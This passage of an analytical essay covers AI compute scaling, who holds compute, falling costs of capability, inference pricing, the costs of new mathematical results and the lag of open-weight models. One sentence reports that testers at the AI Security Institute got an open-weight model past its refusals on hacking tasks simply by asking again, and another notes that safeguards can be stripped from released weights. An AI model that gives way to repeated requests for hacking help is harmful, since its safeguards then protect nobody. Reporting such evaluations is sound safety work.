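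Mertens and colleagues could therefore express any advantage as an equivalent increase in compute. A method that works as well as multiplying compute by *M* adds 0.79 × log₁₀(*M*). Shared progress over the period was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5, and the largest developer advantage to multiplying it by about 61. Compute itself grew about 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Llama 2 scored 30.2 percent, and the table shows what each factor would add to that score by itself.

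| Source of improvement | Equivalent factor of compute | Added log-odds | Score, starting from 30.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared progress | 7.5 | 0.69 | 46% |
| Largest developer advantage | 61 | 1.41 | 64% |
| Growth in compute at the frontier | 5,000 | 2.92 | 89% |

GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 percent, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, date and developer would predict. By this accounting, compute explained 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80 to 90 percent at the frontier.

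Across all 809 models, by contrast, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in performance, and about 47 percent remained unexplained. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Better methods mattered more below the frontier, where the compute needed for a modest score fell steeply.

The frontier result depends on a weak estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used one from the website LifeArchitect.ai that works out at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is probably much too high. Under Denain and Wu's formula, such a run would cost nearly $5 billion even at 35 percent utilisation and $1.50 an hour. That is about what OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024, and nearly ten times the estimate for its final runs. If the true compute figure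 is a tenth as large and the slope stays at 0.79, compute contributed 2.1 rather than 2.9, which is still most of the rise, and GPT-4.5 would look less inefficient.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates. The best model in the last period was then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2 percent and used about 80 times the compute of Llama 2. Compute accounted for 1.5 of the rise of about 1.8 in log-odds. But the compute they list for DeepSeek-V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matches their formula only if *N* is all 671 billion weights. If *N* is the 37 billion weights that the model uses for each token, DeepSeek-V3 used about four times the compute of Llama 2, and compute would account for about 0.5 of the rise. Most of DeepSeek's improvement would then have come from something other than the size of its final training run.

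The effect of compute is also uncertain for the largest models. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, so a 5,000-fold increase would add 1.7. The sample included so few models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that their estimated advantages over small developers are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study therefore provides little evidence about secret techniques at some of the companies most likely to have them.

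The study's scope is also narrow. It relies mainly on one test, although compute's share at the frontier was similar on a second test, of difficult mathematics, at 73 to 75 percent. Many of the 809 models are variants of the same base models. The data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. With those models included, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though it remained the largest factor.

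Developers with more compute usually also have more researchers and better data, so the equation's estimate of compute's effect may include some of theirs. Compute is still the best-supported single explanation for the gains of the largest models, but the data don't justify a figure as exact as 80 to 90 percent. The DeepSeek case also suggests that a company with good methods can get close to the frontier with a much smaller final training run than the leaders use.

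### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover all the compute, owned or rented, that five leading developers used for research, training and inference. The ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
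| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the more certain ones because the company disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The estimate would be about 25 percent higher if it included the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. The estimates for Google and Meta are less certain because both also use their chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

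The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but data centres need time to install them. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were in operation, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it took two quarters, only 12 million were in operation, and the share was about half. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half of the world's compute. The rest probably went to recommendation systems, scientific models, smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models, among others.

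Chips are therefore less concentrated than frontier models, but few organisations have a very large number of chips for one line of research. At $2 an hour, MiniMax's $141 million would rent about 8,000 H100s for a year, less than 0.5% of OpenAI's supply.

A single site can hold several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 500,000 at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis had about 550,000 between them. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* listed Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, half of OpenAI's total capacity nine months earlier. SpaceXAI agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

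Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. In the third quarter, Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025.

Most of the money comes from the largest cloud companies. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending on AI for the year at nearly $700 billion. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77 percent more than in 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported in July, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Epoch AI expected AI investment by all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1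 percent of world output.

Developers that rent computing capacity must commit money years ahead, much as Ford did with the Mustang. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging demand growth by one year could bankrupt the company. Much of the capital belongs to others, as it did for Schumpeter's entrepreneur. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip maker Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion.

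## How a given level of AI capability becomes cheaper

Leading developers pay much more to reach a given level of performance than others pay to match it a few years later. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and conclude that, as training becomes cheaper, a capability can spread to small developers while the largest ones stay ahead.

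### Access and performance

Hardware turns a developer's money into compute, and algorithms turn the compute into performance. If *i* is the sum invested, *f_h* the conversion of dollars into compute and *f_a* the conversion of compute into performance, then performance *p* is

*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*))

A given level of AI capability becomes cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. According to estimates that Pilz and colleagues cite, the compute that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years for machine-learning chips. Algorithmic efficiency has risen faster. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, every nine months.

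Any improvement that makes a given level of AI performance cheaper lets more actors reach that level (the access effect). It also lets the largest spenders advance, because the same budget now buys more performance (the performance effect).

An invented example shows how the two fit together. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending or efficiency adds one point to a model's score, and a useful capability appears at ten points. A large firm spends $1 billion on training, a smaller company $10 million and an individual $10,000.

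| Gain in efficiency | Cost of reaching ten points | Large firm's score | Smaller company's score | Individual's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 10-fold | $1 billion | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 1,000-fold | $10 million | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,000,000-fold | $10,000 | 15 | 13 | 10 |

The capability eventually reaches everybody, but the large firm is always two points ahead of the company and five ahead of the individual. When the individual reaches ten points, the large firm already has the capabilities that appear at fifteen.

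A ceiling on performance would change this. If no model could score more than 12, the large firm would reach that score after a 1,000-fold gain and stop improving, and the others would catch up. Something like this happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. Some ceilings are practical rather than technical. A voice-controlled device that responds to twenty commands would work no better with a model that also recognises rare words.

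The example assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, but AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the largest spenders accounted for most of the increase. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. In the example, a firm that multiplied its spending by 20 would gain another 1.3 points on everyone else.

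### A fixed budget against a growing one

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even if the leaders spend more every year and others do not, the gap between them widens for a while and then closes. The paper compares the best model in existence with a "meek" model, whose developer spends the same sum every year.

They measure performance by loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. Their argument rests on a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to training compute *C*:

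loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest falls by only 30% with each tenfold increase in compute.

Both developers start with $1,000. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, this buys 10²⁰ FLOP. Raising 10²⁰ to the power −0.155 gives 10^(−3.1), or 0.000794, and multiplying by 1070 gives a removable loss of 0.850. The growth rates are as follows:

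- Hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year.
- Better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much each year.
- The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. This figure comes from the fivefold annual growth in the compute of large training runs between 2010 and 2022, divided by the 1.4 that hardware accounts for.

The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, and the leader's by 3.92 × 3.57 = 14 times. Raising each figure to the power −0.155 shows that the removable loss falls to 0.809 of its previous value each year for the fixed-budget model and to 0.664 for the leader's. After *t* years, the gap is

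gap = 0.850 × (0.809^*t* − 0.664^*t*)

| Years | Leader's budget | Removable loss, fixed budget | Removable loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.34 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap peaks when both losses are falling at the same speed. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the date:

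*t* = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 = 3.34 years

After that, the other developer makes faster progress because the leader has so little removable loss left. At the peak, the leader's model assigns the correct next word a probability about 22 percent higher, on average, than the fixed-budget model. After ten years, the advantage is about 9 percent.

In the last row of the table, the twentieth year, the leader would unrealistically be spending roughly the whole output of the world economy. The argument doesn't depend on such spending, because a leader that stopped increasing its budget would lose its advantage sooner. The size of the starting budgets doesn't matter much either. If the leader starts in 2017, it would spend only about $2 million in 2023, its sixth year, far below the $100 million reported for GPT-4. But giving it fifty times as much that year raises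 the gap only from 0.17 to 0.20.

The exponent has a larger effect on when the gap in loss peaks. With the value of 0.057 from an earlier scaling law, the peak comes after nine or ten years. Measured in time, the fixed-budget model falls further behind the leader every year. After ten years, it matches what the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. The gap in loss closes only because each further year of progress at the frontier reduces loss by less.

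It is also debatable whether an advantage of 0.088 is small. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 percent chance of error. By that formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens at the peak and only about 30 after ten years.

The evidence from real models is inconclusive. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best score on the MMLU-Pro test moved closer to the best score overall. But when models were compared by number of weights instead of price, the gap held steady or grew. The argument is also limited to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, may teach skills that this text doesn't contain.

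People who only want to run a model are in a better position than those who want to train one. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, a user can run a model ten times larger for the same money. Under the usual scaling rules, that larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. Before long, such a user could afford to run the best model available, if its developer offered it.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

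Loss in this calculation cannot fall below 1.7, so the leader's room for improvement was always limited. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on such a limit. Its team includes all three people who made the fixed-budget argument. On any bounded measure that rises with compute, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap between a leader and a fixed-budget developer eventually closes because both approach the same limit. On an unbounded measure, the gap may never close.

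They also found where the dividing line lies. Let *P*(*C*) be the performance that a developer gets from compute *C*, on a measure that has no ceiling and grows in a regular way. The gap closes if, and only if,

*P*(*C*) / log(log *C*) → 0 as *C* → ∞

The performance gap between the two developers closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose the developers' compute grows by factors of *a* and *b* a year. The logarithm of compute then grows by log *a* a year for one and log *b* for the other, so the ratio between these logarithms settles at log *b* / log *a*. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, which is 0.66 for growth factors of 3.92 and 14. A measure that grew exactly like log(log *C*) would therefore leave a permanent gap.

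Very few unbounded measures grow as slowly as log(log *C*), which rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 (using natural logarithms) when compute *C* increases from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP. A measure that rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute grows much faster, and the leader's advantage on it increases every year.

A single skill, such as chess, can have measures of both kinds. Suppose each player has a strength, and player A's chance of beating player B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Give a human champion an invented strength of 1, a cheap chess program 99 and an expensive one 9,999. The cheap program beats the champion 99 percent of the time and the expensive one 99.99 percent of the time, so someone who only wants to beat humans has little reason to pay for the better program. But when the programs play each other, the expensive one wins 99 percent of the games. Strength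 has no ceiling in a game without draws, while the chance of beating a given opponent cannot exceed 100 percent. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion.

The length of task that an AI system can complete works in a similar way. Suppose a task has *n* steps and the system gets each one wrong with probability *ε*. It completes the whole task with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*, so the longest task it can complete with probability *q* has about

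*n* ≈ −ln(*q*) / *ε*

steps. A system that fails at 1 percent of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If it fails at 0.1 percent, the figure is 693. Accuracy per step has risen by less than one percentage point, but the system can do tasks ten times as long. Further improvements hardly change the accuracy and keep multiplying the length.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a system succeeds half the time. Their projection starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. Fogelson and colleagues assume that this length doubles every seven months at the frontier, and that a fixed-budget model follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed. The table gives values calculated from their equations.

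| Years after GPT-4 | Task length, leader | Task length, fixed budget | Success on a one-hour task, leader | Success on a one-hour task, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 3.5 | 6.3 hours | 1 hour | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

On one-hour tasks, the leader is 34 percentage points ahead after three and a half years and less than 3 points ahead after ten. By then the leader can do a task that would take a person about seven working years, while the fixed-budget model is limited to tasks of less than two working weeks. This projection is only an illustration, and the leaders have probably improved faster than it shows, since METR's researchers found signs in 2024 that the doubling time had fallen to about four months.

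The right measure depends on what people want to do. A programmer who checks an assistant's work every few hours cares about its accuracy over those hours, and will notice less and less difference between expensive and cheap models. For someone who wants to hand over a whole project, the length of task a model can complete matters more. People can also reasonably disagree about how to measure gains in reliability. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent correct adds less than a point to a test score but removes nine-tenths of the errors, which matters a great deal if each error is serious. Under the scaling law above, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute.

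### Objections to convergence

Even on a measure with a maximum score, the leader may take all the rewards. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lead of a hundredth of a point is enough to win it. Pilz and colleagues expect this in trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the whole profit, and in lawsuits, where each side only has to beat the other.

Fogelson and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't cover rewards that depend only on rank, but reply that luck often affects who wins. Suppose one model answers 99.9 percent of questions correctly and another 99 percent. In a contest of a single question, the better model wins outright only about 1 percent of the time, and nearly all the other contests are ties. This reply is convincing for short contests but much less so for long ones, and competition between firms is usually more like a long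 contest. Over 1,000 questions, the better model would make about one mistake and the other about ten, so the better model would nearly always win.

Another objection is that large developers may gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the growth rate of 2.8 a year, treats progress as the same at every scale. Over 2012 to 2023, that rate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. To find out which inventions produced this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much more compute the models without them needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Adding other researchers' estimates for methods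 they had not tested brought the total to less than 100, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

The likely explanation is that some improvements help more as compute increases. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, largely replaced the older LSTM after 2017. In the experiments, it needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold reduction. A better rule for dividing compute between more weights and more training data reduces the compute needed by another factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale reduce it by a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. At very small scales, the gain over the whole period may have been only 20-fold,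 less than the gain from cheaper hardware.

This result is extrapolated a long way from experiments whose largest model had only 29 million weights, and small errors in the slope for LSTMs would change the multipliers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for changes in the scaling exponents and found them negligible. But it relied on published models, and the newer ones were usually also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. A controlled experiment avoids that problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown, but the experiments only make it more likely than not. Its appendix considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if a developer has enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a developer with little compute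 would soon stop benefiting from new ideas.

Fogelson and colleagues reply that such an advantage has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending, so gaps on bounded measures still close eventually. That is correct, but they could take a long time to close. If algorithms gave a developer with a fixed budget only a 1.3-fold gain each year, roughly the rate implied by a 20-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, the gap in loss after ten years would be 0.32 instead of 0.088.

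They give a similar reply about secrecy: the fixed-budget developer keeps improving as long as some progress is shared, though slower sharing again means a longer wait. Leading companies may keep their best methods to themselves, as the advantages that Mertens and colleagues estimated for some developers suggest. OpenAI published GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

### How fast algorithms improve

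All these calculations depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers usually estimate it from the improvement in performance that compute doesn't explain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

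where *k* is what a developer gains from more compute and *b* is the quality of its methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, such as Meta's Llama 2, because the developer had trained them all in much the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. An improvement of that size is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

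The estimate is very uncertain. Two of the three model families gave rates of 4 and 5 a year, but Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also assumed that progress is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

The capability scale has no upper limit and rises with the logarithm of compute, so a leader's advantage on it would keep growing. If the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, its lead over a developer with a fixed budget and access to the same methods grows by 0.168 × ln 3.57, or about 0.21 points, a year. After two and a half years, the increase would roughly equal the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

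If progress does depend on scale, it has no single rate. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains ever larger Transformers using a method called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 percent a year when they are compared with an LSTM of the same compute, but the same models show no growth when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they are always about twice as efficient.

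Despite these problems, most central estimates are that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2 to 6 a year. Even at the bottom of that range, a training run that costs $100 million today would need only about $3 million of compute in five years, before counting cheaper chips. That would widen access considerably, although $3 million is still a lot for a small group.

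### What users pay

The price of running models has fallen even faster by some measures. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026. But the median covers whatever models are on sale at the time, and prices in the data range from $0.01 to $150, so it could have fallen simply because companies released more small models.

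A better method is to fix a score on a test and track the price of reaching it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that this price fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and did more reasoning before answering. Both trends are roughly what Pilz and colleagues would predict.

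Other estimates, for particular tests, put the fall in price at 9-fold to 900-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why such figures overstate progress in algorithms. Developers can get the same capability from a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, by training it for longer than usual or on the outputs of a larger model (distillation). Cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Part of the fall in users' prices therefore comes from higher spending on training, a fixed cost that favours developers with a lot of capital and many customers.

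*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It used 21,024 posted prices and a scale of capability to estimate how prices changed across the whole market at constant quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, but it did not fall between January and July 2026. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead released better models at similar prices. Two months with important releases accounted for half of the decline.

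Zhu's index covers the whole market, including customers who pay for the best models, while the fixed-score method tracks only the cheapest model that is good enough. A small group with a particular job to do can switch to the cheapest adequate model, so the fixed-score method fits its situation better. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than earlier studies had found.

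Price per token can also mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they use. If the price of a token halves but a new model uses four times as many to finish a job, the job costs twice as much. According to Zhu, a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman estimated that the cost of completing a given task had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's own data do not establish any quality-adjusted decline per task, but they cover only 14 of the 87 models on that study's frontier of cheapest models, and they apply token counts from summer 2026 to all earlier months. He says his data cannot test the 13-fold estimate, so the rate of decline per task is still unsettled.

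### The cost of a new result

These prices apply to work that some model can already do. Getting a result that nobody has obtained before costs more, because most attempts fail. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

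Five models each made one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Four solved none, and the fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two, for $218 and $247. Its whole run cost about $20,000.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. The five solutions took more than $220,000 of compute, or about $44,000 each. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, and Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, once for $47. The 14 successful attempts together cost at most about $5,400, so more than 97 percent of the money was spent on failed attempts. Someone who already knew which problems Astra could solve would have needed only a few thousand dollars, just as building a capability later costs less than building it first.

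An individual could afford one attempt at $300, but not the whole search, and the cost of the search excludes the far larger sum that OpenAI spent developing Astra. However, the same mathematics might cost less if the proofs didn't have to be written in Lean, which adds a lot of work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

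By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems in its *FrontierMath Erdős* test (2026) as solved, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. In the paper that introduced the test, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) complain that companies announcing mathematical results often disclose neither how many attempts they made nor how much compute they used. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell from the number of solved problems whether new results are becoming cheaper or companies are paying for more attempts.

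## How finished models are copied and released

A company that spends billions of dollars developing a frontier model ends up with a file that a computer can copy in hours. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1,560.94 gigabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron. They fit on a two-terabyte drive made for home computers, and downloading them at one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours.

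Factories are much harder to copy than finished models. A firm that wants a second chip factory has to buy the machines again and find people who can run them. Much of what those people know is tacit knowledge, which is learned by practice and hard to pass on in writing. A copied model works as well as the original on suitable hardware, even without help from the people who trained it. But the weights come without the training data, the code or the results of failed experiments, so they reveal little about how to train the next model.

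Outsiders can use a developer's model in four ways: the developer can publish the weights, a rival can train its own model on the developer's model's answers (distillation), a thief can steal the weights, or customers can pay to use the model on the developer's servers.

### Open release

A developer can release a model openly without anyone else's cooperation by posting its weights, usually on the website Hugging Face. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that K3's successor appeared there in November. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, train it further on their own data and use it for as long as they like.

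AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can strip out its safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, it occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Developers can still attach conditions to a model they release or limit what it can do. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that companies with revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement before they sell access to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from the model's training. The company says K3.1 Pro solves 81 percent of the problems on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version.

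### How far open-weight models lag

To measure the lag, researchers take the best open-weight model on a given date and find when the best model of any kind was at the same level. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI did this for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months.

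That test is lenient, because a model can pass even if it is probably worse than its rival. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Their margins of error overlap enough that the two could be equal. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

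AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares models only on hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a real attacker has to do.

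AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed, but it is doubtful that it will keep narrowing. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, though on a different index.

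*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general figures, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

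The 64-day and four-month figures measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show a great improvement. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day of its release, when a model's lag is shortest. The lag then grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, and by December 3 it had reached 93 days. Edwards and Emberson's four-month figure is an average over all days, including the long waits between releases.

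In June, Dborin (2026) reported in *Prediction* that the average lag across 18 separate tests was just under five months and had hardly changed. That is a good reason not to believe that the lag would reach zero on December 3, a fairly well-known date that Dborin got by extending the trend on one popular index.

All these figures may be too low. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with tests with private questions. Part of that difference may arise because testers, to keep their questions secret, often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. Leading companies also have better models than the ones they sell, and no public index includes those.

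### What a lag in months leaves out

The same lag can mean a small or large difference in ability, depending on how fast the best models improved in the meantime. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But by the time GLM-5.2 was released, the best closed model on sale scored 60.

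How far K3.1 Pro appears to trail the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, also depends on the index. On the one that Raschka used, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, which makes K3.1 Pro appear to have nearly caught up. On Artificial Analysis's main index, they scored 47 and 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

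A single score also averages over very different skills. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reprints Moonshot's own results, in which K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 58.2 percent on a test of work at a computer's command line. K3.1 Pro lost by 38.1 to 68.1 on a test of scientific work at the command line, and by 74.7 to 100 on a test of exploiting software flaws.

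For most users, whether a model is good enough for the job matters more than how far it lags behind the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Despite the similar lags, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but open-weight models became far more useful over those 18 months, mainly because the whole field had advanced.

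A lower price can also make up for a lag. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user with thousands of routine tasks would choose DeepSeek, but someone defending a network against an attacker with the newest model would not. For the defender, a four-month lag is the time available to prepare.

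### The hardware for a large model and a small one

Downloading a model is much easier than running it. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in four bits (half a byte) each, and its file is 1,561 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have 2,304 gigabytes of memory, enough for the file and the working data. Eight of the older B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes, which is 25 too few for the file alone. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, therefore gives 16 B200s as the minimum.

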